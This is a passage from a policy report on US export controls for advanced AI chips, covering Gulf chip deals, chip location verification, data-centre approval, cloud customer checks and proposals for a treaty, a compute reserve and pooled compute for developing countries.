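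France's leading AI company, Mistral, is in a similar position. The data centre it announced in June 2025 was to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, about 45,000 H100-equivalents. France benefits from having a developer and a data centre under its own law. If Fable disappeared from France overnight, Mistral's models would keep running on the chips Nvidia had already delivered.

Malaysia has tried to start further up the supply chain. In March 2025 it agreed to pay Arm, a British chip design company, $250 million over ten years for designs and training, hoping that Malaysian companies would produce their own chips. The sum is small for this industry, and a Malaysian company would still need a manufacturer like TSMC to make an advanced chip, which the November rule has made harder to arrange.

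These programmes protect countries against a sudden cut-off, and the protection grows with the number of chips delivered beforehand. They do little to discourage the United States from rationing chips. While it is willing to sell, the programmes bring large orders to American companies and give buyers another reason to stay on good terms with Washington, since they will eventually need to replace the hardware.

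### Chips from China

Brazil is the clearest case of a government trying to buy from both the United States and China. In August 2026, the government changed its plans for one AI supercomputer and was expected to spend two billion reais (about $400 million) on two, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). If half the money went to the American machine and all of that was spent on H100 chips at $25,000 each, it would buy about 8,000. The real number would be lower, since a supercomputer also needs networking, cooling and storage.

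Machado da Costa (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*, that Serpro, the state company that runs much of the federal government's computing, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it. Brazil had decided to buy a Chinese machine three months before BIS restricted the country under the November rule, so the decision was not a response to the rule, though the rule has strengthened the case for it. If Washington now refuses the licence for the American machine, Brazil will be able to get only the Chinese one.

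Huawei has been looking for such customers. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it had approached buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering older Ascend chips in quantities of a few thousand at most. None had agreed to a deal by then. Huawei has too few chips to supply a country that wants to train large models, but Serpro's needs may be easier to meet, because a tax office mostly needs to run models, not train them.

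American law can also reach Chinese alternatives to US chips. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably designed or made in breach of US export controls, and that companies using them could face penalties. It first said that using them "anywhere in the world" was a violation, then removed those words after China protested. BIS seems unlikely to try to punish a Brazilian state company for using the chips, but a Brazilian bank that does business in New York might still hesitate to buy them.

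A Huawei machine changes whom Brazil depends on for parts and software. That is an improvement if Brazil wants to avoid having a single supplier that can cut everything off. The immediate loss to the United States is at most a few hundred million dollars in sales. It would lose more only if several governments made the same choice and their engineers learned Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's.

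### Who can make rationing expensive

China is the only country whose response has clearly changed American export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List to any firm at least half owned by those companies. Ten days later China announced that it would require licences for rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, much like America's foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments suspended their new rules for a year. That summer, Howard Lutnick had said that Washington's decision to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China was linked to the same dispute over magnets.

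China warned of retaliation again after the November 2026 rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the United States issued the rule just as Trump set off for China, and that Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings. He was due to see Xi on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. If he is using the rule to bargain with China, Washington might relax it to satisfy China, and Malaysia's complaints would have little effect on the outcome.

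Other countries control parts of the supply chain that the United States can't easily replace, but most had little reason to use that leverage in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule put the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, the countries best able to retaliate, in its top tier, which gave them the least reason to do so. The order about Anthropic's models carried a greater risk of retaliation because it treated the Netherlands no better than Brazil.

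Brazil's rare earths may give it more bargaining power in future. It has the world's second-largest reserves, after China, though it mines very little so far. If the United States wants a supply that Beijing can't cut off, Brazil could ask for chips in return.

Singapore and Malaysia can offer Washington their cooperation. BIS has had few officers in the region, and it cannot inspect servers in Johor without Malaysia's consent. If both governments refused to share customs records or admit inspectors, BIS would find it much harder to tell honest buyers from smugglers. But it could then refuse licences for both, and a country that withheld its help alone would probably lose its chip supply first. The four Southeast Asian governments would be harder to punish if they acted together. So far each appears to have approached Washington separately, even though their leaders attended the same summit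 in Manila. Singapore would have the most to lose from a joint refusal, now that American officials have invited it to help write the standard for everyone else.

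## Controlling customers, uses and locations in place of countries

Singapore and the United States have not yet published their criteria for a trustworthy data centre. Such criteria could matter well beyond Singapore, because American officials would have less reason to put every company in a country under the same licence requirement if they could tell which data centres were safe. They could also check who rents the chips, where the chips are, or what models people train on them. The United States could run any of these checks without a treaty, and it has tried most of them in some form. But the checks address different ways that restricted users could get computing power, and some would leave a buyer with less control over its compute than a quota would.

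### Approving data centres one by one

An operator that wants approval sends BIS details of its owners, customers, chips and security. Officials from several departments review the application and may visit the site. Once they approve it, suppliers can send chips to the site without applying for a licence each time. In return, the operator keeps records, files reports and allows inspections. BIS can withdraw the approval if it suspects a problem.

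BIS opened a scheme of this kind to data centres in September 2024, building on a programme it had started in 2007 for trusted civilian buyers in China. It seems to have approved no one before January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the scheme with universal and national validated end users. These new statuses came with security obligations, some of which BIS delayed until 15 January 2026, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. BIS dropped the rule well before that date. The United States has therefore designed two approval schemes for data centres but learned little about how well they work.

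The main weakness of approving data centres is that chips can be moved after an inspection. If BIS had approved Megaspeed's data centres before its 50,000 chips went missing, the approval would have been worthless afterwards. Someone has to return regularly to check serial numbers. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, so visiting each twice a year would mean 234 inspections in one country, too many for BIS's few officers in the region. BIS could accept reports from private auditors, as it accepts laboratory tests of H200s bound for China, but then it would have to check the auditors.

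Approval would still be an improvement for the Malaysian company in Johor. It could buy more chips after showing that its 2,000 were in the building and who was using them. If BIS held the American company next door to the same standard, the rules would come close to satisfying the equal-treatment version of the entitlement claim. A hospital with 100 chips would gain less, because much of the cost of a secure site and its paperwork is fixed. Small buyers would need an exemption like the one in the Diffusion Rule.

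### Chips for safeguards in the Gulf

The United States has more experience bargaining with whole governments. In these deals, the buyer's government promises to guard against diversion and usually to invest in the United States, and Washington issues licences in batches as it becomes satisfied.

In the largest deal, made in May 2025, the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the two countries planned a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Egan. If the chips were all GB300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, a year's imports would equal 1.25 million H100s, about 25 times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap. Reuters reported at the time that a fifth of the chips would go to G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Saudi Arabia's deal, announced the same week,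 consisted of company agreements worth more than $80 billion. Egan notes that officials were still working out the details, including the security measures, two months later.

Chip deliveries have lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each (about 87,500 H100-equivalents) for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Microsoft, which had its own licences, said that month that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. The A100 is the generation before the H100, so this was about 6,800 H100-equivalents. In October 2026, seventeen months after the deal, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the campus's first 200 megawatts as due to start operating that year. At about two kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts would run 100,000 chips, a fifth of one year's allowance.

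By then the UAE no longer needed to ask for most of them. On 10 July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI. The notice cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* treats the decision as a reward, which seems fair, since a country's help against Iran is little evidence that chips are safe in its data centres.

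Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that G42 may buy the best processors without limit but in return must become an American company within nine months, or by about April 2027. The UAE would then host an enormous amount of compute, but its national champion would be under American law. The July change did not cover Saudi Arabia, whose buyers still need licences.

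Qatar's recent deal follows a similar pattern. According to iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, the deal covers up to 300,000 chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for the Qatari company Qai and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies will run.

These deals could provide far more compute than any quota the United States has proposed, but they are favours, and Brazil has neither a trillion dollars invested in America nor a part in a war with Iran to offer in return. The buyer's plans also depend on one supplier. In October an Nvidia executive said the Iran conflict had not changed the company's plans in the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Five weeks later the scandal over Jensen Huang had put those plans in doubt again, and *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026)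 lists Abu Dhabi's campus and Saudi Arabia's data centres among the projects exposed to it.

Mattone reports that critics of the UAE deal fear G42 will rent its new compute to China. Since November, renting compute to China on a large scale has required an American licence, so a general control on customers now provides part of the protection that each agreement was supposed to provide separately.

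### Renting from American clouds

The United States could also have American companies keep the chips and rent them to foreigners. A cloud provider would confirm who a customer was, who owned it and what it wanted the chips for, then count the chip-hours it used. In earlier work, Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers get warnings as a customer approached a set limit, without looking at its data or code. If the customer's answers didn't make sense, the provider could suspend the account.

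Much of this is already possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of supervising compute by how close they are to being usable. Providers' billing records, which show the type and number of chips and how long they ran, are ready now, and identity checks need only some further work. Software can also infer what a customer is doing from its chips' power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. At that rate, a provider running 10,000 jobs would misjudge about 500 of them. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

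President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order a year later. The H200 licences for China include similar customer screening.

A customer can defeat these checks by splitting its business among providers. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,500 chips, but no single rental would cross the November threshold, and each provider would see only its own share. This would work well for running a model, because separate copies can answer separate users, but badly for training a large one, which needs the chips close together. Customer checks are therefore better at stopping China from training frontier models on rented chips than at stopping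 it from running them.

In Rhodium Group's permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. Washington could monitor these customers and cut them off, but the American lead in compute would still shrink. Supervised renting mostly fails as a way to keep compute from China, though it may work as a way to stop particular Chinese users or to keep the option of withdrawing access later.

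A Malaysian start-up could get compute this way within hours, without a building or a country licence, but it would own nothing and would depend on the provider. Egan wants the United States to promote privacy-preserving technology to ease partners' worries about sovereignty. Some chips can already keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, so that the company running the data centre can't read it. That would protect a tax office's records from Microsoft or an American court, but it wouldn't stop anyone from cutting off the office's access to computing.

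### Chips that report where they are

A chip can help to prove its own location if it contains a secret key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the time the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

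If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. The chip's owner could delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but couldn't make the signal arrive sooner. The result is too rough to identify a building, which is an advantage if the only question is whether the chip has gone to China.

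The chip has to answer, and a smuggler could disconnect it. Officials would then have to find out whether the chip was in Shenzhen or just under repair. A skilled engineer might also extract the key from a chip in China and use a computer in Malaysia to answer in its place.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate the location of its newest chips from the delay in their communications. However, its trade association told Congress in March 2026 that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's own representatives were more confident in private and told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*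 (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Both positions could be partly right, because it is much easier to track the chips of a customer who cooperates than those of one with a laboratory and a reason to cheat.

Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of verification compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to a foreign country or resold inside one. The department could choose the mechanism, and its options include signals from the chip and a "periodic" audit of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the sensible objection that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can return the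 chips before they arrive, or remove other evidence.

The act now has a good chance of becoming law. Its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill also includes the Match Act, on chipmaking machines, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that the Chinese government had objected in July. Lawmakers' anger at Nvidia after Huang's testimony helped to get the three bills through, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence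 bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Congress was on course to pass the controls within days. If the negotiated text kept the committee's deadline, Commerce would have to require the first mechanisms by about the end of 2027.

Even a perfect location system would miss rented compute, which is probably a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling. It would have shown where Megaspeed's missing chips were, or at least that they had stopped responding to location checks, but it would not have flagged the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

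To learn what a chip is doing, officials would need it to count its own calculations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If work had begun in 2026, that would be between 2031 and 2034. By then, Chinese factories may be making enough unmetered chips to make the scheme ineffective.

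### Limits on training and on running models

Chatham House thinks it is a mistake to rely on any single control, especially one on hardware. It proposes that the United States and its partners "govern through layers". Governments would limit the compute used to train powerful models. They would also control who can use finished models, what they can ask and how much. Cloud companies would verify users of the most advanced systems. A developer might get round one of these controls, but Chatham House expects it would be much harder to get round all three at once.

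The European Union already requires developers to assess the risks of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and to report serious incidents. On the same assumptions as before, the Johor company's 2,000 H100s would take about 146 days to reach that threshold, and the 758 chips that a Chinese tenant can rent without a licence would take a little over a year. Under such a rule, the company could buy its chips freely and would take on duties only if it trained a model above the threshold.

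A fixed threshold for training compute goes out of date in two ways. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so the threshold catches more and more ordinary models. Better algorithms let developers build models with dangerous abilities while staying below it. Regulators also depend on developers to report their own compute figures, and Ansari found no government with an independent way to check them.

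Controlling how models are run leaves a bigger gap. Anthropic can refuse a dangerous request because the request arrives at its servers. Once Moonshot has published Kimi K3, anyone with three servers can run it, and no company can refuse their requests. This layer works on the most advanced closed models but not on the open ones a few months behind them. The American order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a crude version of this layer that sorted people by nationality.

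Chatham House concedes that the layers need allies to apply the same rules, because otherwise developers will work in whichever country doesn't apply them. It also points out that American and Chinese companies run most of the world's AI infrastructure, so the controls would last only as long as Washington or Beijing wanted them to. Still, a training threshold is the easiest of these controls to reconcile with equal treatment. A government can apply it equally to developers in São Paulo and San Francisco, because the danger of a model doesn't depend on where its developer is based.

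### How far the November rule has moved

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 partly replaces controls on countries with controls on customers and uses. Its control on data centres depends on who rents the chips and for what purpose, regardless of where the data centre is or who owns it. BIS will consider each application on its merits, so it could in principle approve a request from a Chinese hospital that it would refuse from a Chinese weapons laboratory.

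But the control identifies risky customers by country too. A hospital chain based in Shanghai needs a licence for 800 rented H100s, while a reckless start-up based in Oslo doesn't. Companies can also move their headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did from China to Singapore in 2025, and a company that moved thoroughly might fall outside the control. BIS tells data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership, which helps, but the licence requirement itself depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

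The list of five countries hasn't changed, and a Malaysian or Brazilian company can't earn an exemption through good conduct. BIS could extend the exemption for American owners to any owner that filed the same reports and passed an inspection, which would turn the country list into a form of data-centre approval. Morrison Foerster advises companies to use the rule's comment period to question the threshold for Chinese tenants and how BIS adds linked sites together, but a Malaysian company would have more to gain from asking about the exemption.

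The alternatives compare as follows.

| Option | Risk it addresses | Who decides | What the buyer controls | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre approval | Smuggling, theft and unsuitable tenants at known sites | BIS, site by site | Its own chips, subject to inspection | High: repeated visits to every site |
| Government agreement | Whatever the two sides negotiate, usually diversion | The White House and the buyer's government | Chips on its soil, often under American owners | Moderate for BIS, with heavy political bargaining |
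| American clouds with customer checks | Misuse by identifiable tenants | The cloud company, under US rules | Its data and models, but not the machines | Low for BIS, since the provider does most of the work |
| Location reporting | Smuggling | BIS and the chip designer | Its own chips and their use | Low per chip once built, plus inspections when chips go silent |
| Layered controls | Dangerous training and dangerous use | Each government, with model and cloud companies | Its own chips, with duties above a threshold | High: regulators need technical staff and allies |

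No single option prevents both smuggling and renting. Location reporting combined with the existing control on tenants would cover much of both without a list of countries. It would also put the burden where most of the evidence is. Neither this combination nor the five-country list would do anything about the chips that China makes for itself.

### Unequal control instead of unequal quantity

Governments that object to the country list may object to its replacement too. Vipra, a fellow at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that controls built into chips would let one government decide what the whole world may do with advanced AI. These controls would let someone else monitor the chips and shut them down, and Vipra expects them to be used beyond their original purpose, as facial recognition has been. A system that Washington introduced to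 find smugglers could later be used against a company that competed with an American one. Foreign buyers also couldn't check whether the United States kept unmonitored chips for itself or had left a secret way into theirs.

China has already acted on this suspicion. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. Tracking could also hurt sales, because Huawei can now advertise chips without American tracking.

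Location reporting is a much milder power than the one Vipra fears. Knowing that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur reveals almost nothing about its owner's business, and the signal by itself can't turn the chip off. Vipra's objection is strongest against American clouds, where the provider can already cut customers off. A country with a small quota of its own chips can run what it likes on them, while one that rents unlimited compute from those clouds can do so only until Washington objects.

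Supporters of these controls reply that buyers would get wider access in return for accepting inspection. Three companies that make location technology told congressional leaders in June 2026 that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), which relays NBC. They admitted that they would profit, but the argument is still good in principle. BIS restricts Malaysia mainly because it can't see where the chips go, and reliable verification would remove that reason. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors on similar terms.

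But those countries got a treaty right in return, and the inspectors work for an international agency. Singapore has offered to let American officials in but still needs licences. Under the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, the Commerce Department would recommend ways to make export controls more flexible once chips had these mechanisms, but the chips would not be exempt from country licences. If the act exempted chips with a working location signal, the Malaysian company in Johor could judge for itself whether the bargain was worthwhile.

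The United States could also share the information by letting the Malaysian government run the server in Kuala Lumpur and see the same data as BIS. That would give Johari Abdul Ghani the information he requested from Washington in December about who has the chips. Making the arrangement reciprocal would be harder, since the act covers exported chips but not those in Texas. But a shared record would at least give Malaysia evidence for disputing its place on the list. Without an exemption or access to the records, the Malaysian company would have to report where its chips were and would still need a licence to buy more.

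## Guaranteed and shared access to compute

The Malaysian company would still need a licence after proving where its chips were, because the United States would have promised it nothing in return. A treaty could commit buyers to accept inspection and suppliers to stop blocking sales. Countries without chips can also do a lot for themselves by sharing data centres, paying into a common fund, or making sure that the models they depend on run on machines at home. But only the treaty would give the United States much less reason to ration chips.

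### Chips in exchange for rules

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, calls his version of the treaty the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country unless a new International AI Agency had found that country compliant with its safety rules. This promise is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that have not accepted IAEA safeguards. A country that failed the assessment could change its rules and ask for another.

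Only a few governments would have to join at the start, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together control the chip supply chain. Other countries would join to keep buying chips. Belfield thinks this pressure would last, because chips go out of date too fast for a country to stock up and then leave.

To qualify, a country would have to regulate its own AI developers. They would tell their government before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, report how they protect the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Owners of large data centres would report what they have. The agency would begin by checking documents and might later monitor the data centres directly. In one method, an auditor sends small computing puzzles to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip can answer in time, so a missing answer suggests that the chip may be busy with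 an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and look for tampering in a random sample of racks.

Members would also track the chips, starting with a registry of serial numbers. Belfield thinks the registry could work with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Audits of suppliers would follow, then security features inside the chips. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last stage. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade before states agreed on its standard inspection terms.

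The training rules would barely affect the company in Johor, because its 2,000 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations on the assumptions used earlier. If Malaysia qualified, the company could buy more chips on the same terms as a company in Norway, as the equal-treatment version of the entitlement claim requires. But members would be promising only not to sell to countries that fail to qualify. Unless they also promised to sell to those that do, Malaysia could pass every inspection and still be on the Commerce Department's list.

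A working agreement would deal with two of the American reasons for rationing. The registry and audits would make diversion easier to detect, and the training rules would cover dangerous models wherever developers built them. The United States would still want to stay ahead of China. Belfield expects the agency to start without China, because the two countries are rivals, China objects to the chip controls and the United States fears espionage. He also argues that the agreement would treat China better than the present controls do, since China could regain access by giving verifiable assurances. But it is hard to see how China could give those assurances through an agency that had not admitted it.

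The United States has several reasons to refuse. It could no longer use chips to reward a government for help in a war, as it did with the United Arab Emirates, and it would have to accept the agency's judgement of its own developers. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and under the rule Belfield describes, Taiwan would have to stop shipping them to the United States if the agency found the country non-compliant. No administration is likely to sign that, and the present one dislikes much weaker proposals. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so Washington does not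 refuse every agreement.

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be small. Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, so the registry would be missing a large number of chips from the start.

### A reserve like the nuclear fuel bank

A supply guarantee can be much narrower than a treaty on who may buy. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a stock of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill the core of one typical large reactor. A country can apply to buy from this fuel bank if its normal supply has failed for political or other exceptional reasons and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must have accepted inspection of all its nuclear material and must pay the market price, but it does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium itself. Donors including the United States, the European Union, the United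 Arab Emirates and a charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett gave about $150 million to set up the bank and run it for its first 20 years.

The donors paid because a country that can count on nuclear fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. A compute reserve might similarly give Brazil less reason to buy from Huawei. The benefit to the United States would be smaller, though, because neither Brazil nor Malaysia can credibly threaten to build its own equivalent of Nvidia.

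Uranium keeps for decades, but chips in a warehouse lose much of their value within a few years. A compute bank would therefore have to keep its chips running and rent them to ordinary customers, who would agree to give up their access if a member lost its supply. One advantage over a fuel bank is that it could give the member access over a network within hours, without shipping anything.

A reactor eventually stops without new fuel, but a data centre keeps running without new chips. Countries that rent their compute or rely on a foreign model therefore have the greatest need for an emergency reserve, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026. A reserve of a few thousand chips could keep a tax office or a hospital system running on an openly released model. It could not replace a lost order for 50,000 chips, because the need for compute has no natural limit, unlike a reactor's need for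 fuel, which is limited by the size of its core.

The biggest difficulty for a compute bank is ownership. The IAEA bought its uranium from French and Kazakh companies, and no single government can stop it from delivering. A bank of Nvidia chips would remain subject to American export rules wherever it was located. If the United States cut off Malaysia, it could also forbid the bank to serve Malaysia. The bank would work only if the United States gave up that power in advance, or if the bank used Huawei chips, which are in short supply. With an American waiver, the bank would meet the non-obstruction version of the claim in emergencies and for small amounts of compute, but it would not change the reasons for rationing.

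### What 3 billion dollars would buy

In New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres said the target for his proposed fund for AI was 3 billion US dollars, which he called less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations text of his speech). He warned that without such investment, many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age (UN News, 2026).

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended a global fund for AI capacity-building in September 2024. In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report on ways to finance this work, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have little computing power, unreliable electricity and almost no AI specialists. Tier 1 countries have basic machines in universities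 or government offices and are trying out a few uses, while tier 4 countries build leading models. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* gives an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The fund was therefore meant to help countries acquire basic capacity rather than compete with OpenAI.

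Contributions would be voluntary. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the delivery of the 2025 report as complete, but that does not mean the money has been raised. The UN's record of raising money for this kind of work is modest. An older and separate body, the Digital Cooperation Fund, has collected commitments since 2023 from donors including Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation. These came to $8.6 million by March 2026, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The new fund's target is about 350 times that. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the fundraising.

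Suppose the whole $3 billion arrived and all of it went on chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 current chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 for each installed chip. The fund could then buy between

$3,000,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 60,000 chips

and

$3,000,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 100,000 chips.

They also put the price of a one-gigawatt data centre at almost $40 billion. At that rate, $3 billion pays for about 75 megawatts, enough to run only 42,000 to 58,000 chips. They take some of these prices from a consultancy and warn that the uncertainty is wide. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 chips, so the fund for the entire developing world would buy the equivalent of 8 to 18 per cent of one American site.

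The fund would then have to pay to power the chips. A cluster of 100,000 draws 130 to 180 megawatts, which costs roughly $90 million to $125 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The fund would also have to replace the chips when they wore out or fell too far behind newer ones.

Still, 60,000 to 100,000 chips could run existing models for many countries if nobody used them to train a frontier model. Split evenly among the roughly 160 countries where nobody can rent a GPU, they would give each country about 375 to 625. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve its Kimi K3 model properly, though 18 H100s could barely hold a copy. Each country could therefore run between five and nine copies, or fewer once the fund had paid for training courses and data.

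This is the mildest form of the claim that countries are entitled to be provided with compute, since donors would owe nothing until they chose to give. It would most help countries such as Senegal, where the obstacle is money. It would help Brazil much less, because a seller would still need an American licence to ship the chips after the UN had paid for them.

### Public compute and bulk buying

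Before the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, two coalitions of campaigners called for something more permanent, a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Global Digital Justice Forum describes itself as a network of 45 organisations and the Global South Alliance as one of 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issue a joint statement*. Under their proposal, a central hub would coordinate research centres in several countries, and researchers and innovators from developing countries could use the machines.

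Their main argument is about who owns the infrastructure. They point out that even open-source models often depend on a company's private systems for hosting and distribution (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). A government can download a free model but may still have to rent the computers to run it. The groups also want rich and poor countries to have "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which the countries that did most to cause a problem, and can best afford to fix it, do more.

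CERN's members pay according to their national income, which would suit the groups' idea of fairness. But thousands of physicists can study data from the same collision, whereas an hour on a chip that goes to a laboratory in Nairobi can't also go to one in Dhaka. Somebody would have to allocate the hours. A committee of member states might do so by population, scientific merit or contribution, but it would face the arguments over equality that the BRICS leaders avoided.

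American rules would make that committee's work harder. China calls itself a developing country, and if the facility offered Chinese companies more compute than 758 H100s provide, its chip suppliers would need an American licence, wherever the facility was located. The organisers could keep their supply of chips by excluding Chinese companies, but then a project meant to escape the power of a few states would be applying the export policy of one of them. Public compute would satisfy the provision version of the claim more firmly than the UN fund, because users would have a standing right to apply, but it would not change the reasons the United States rations chips.

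Fabro Steibel, who runs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, has proposed copying Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. In the session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), he described three groups, one to raise and account for the money, one to decide what to buy, and one to decide how to share it. He said Gavi now buys more than a third of the vaccines purchased worldwide each year. A Canadian official on the panel agreed that countries bargain better together, and mentioned a $10 million commitment from Canada and Britain to build a shared compute network.

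Bulk buying works for vaccines partly because a manufacturer can make extra doses cheaply and wants a reliable customer. Chipmakers already have more reliable customers than they can supply. OpenAI's representative told the same panel that "the problem is everyone needs more". Even the whole $3 billion would buy less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, so a buyers' club of poor countries could not expect much of a discount. It might get a place in the queue, which could be worth more than a discount.

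### Sharing a data centre with the neighbours

Neighbouring governments can pool compute without a world body. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions" of countries that share machines and expertise. Its examples are the European Union's AI plan, a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African scheme that builds models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies. Charging in local currencies matters because a university in Lagos that earns naira but rents chips in dollars pays more whenever the naira falls.

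Pooling compute saves money because a small country rarely keeps a large cluster busy all year. It also lets the group build where electricity is cheap. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, advises the EU to resist putting compute in every member state and to concentrate it where energy is cheap. This makes engineering sense but is politically awkward, because each government that pays will want some of the data centres on its own territory.

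Countries could also use a shared site to legally avoid part of the November 2026 rule, because the country licence depends on where the chips go. Malaysian hospitals could rent from a jointly owned data centre in India, where sellers currently need no country licence. The control on tenants would not apply to the hospitals because Malaysia is not under an American arms embargo. This arrangement is vulnerable because the Commerce Secretary can add India to the list.

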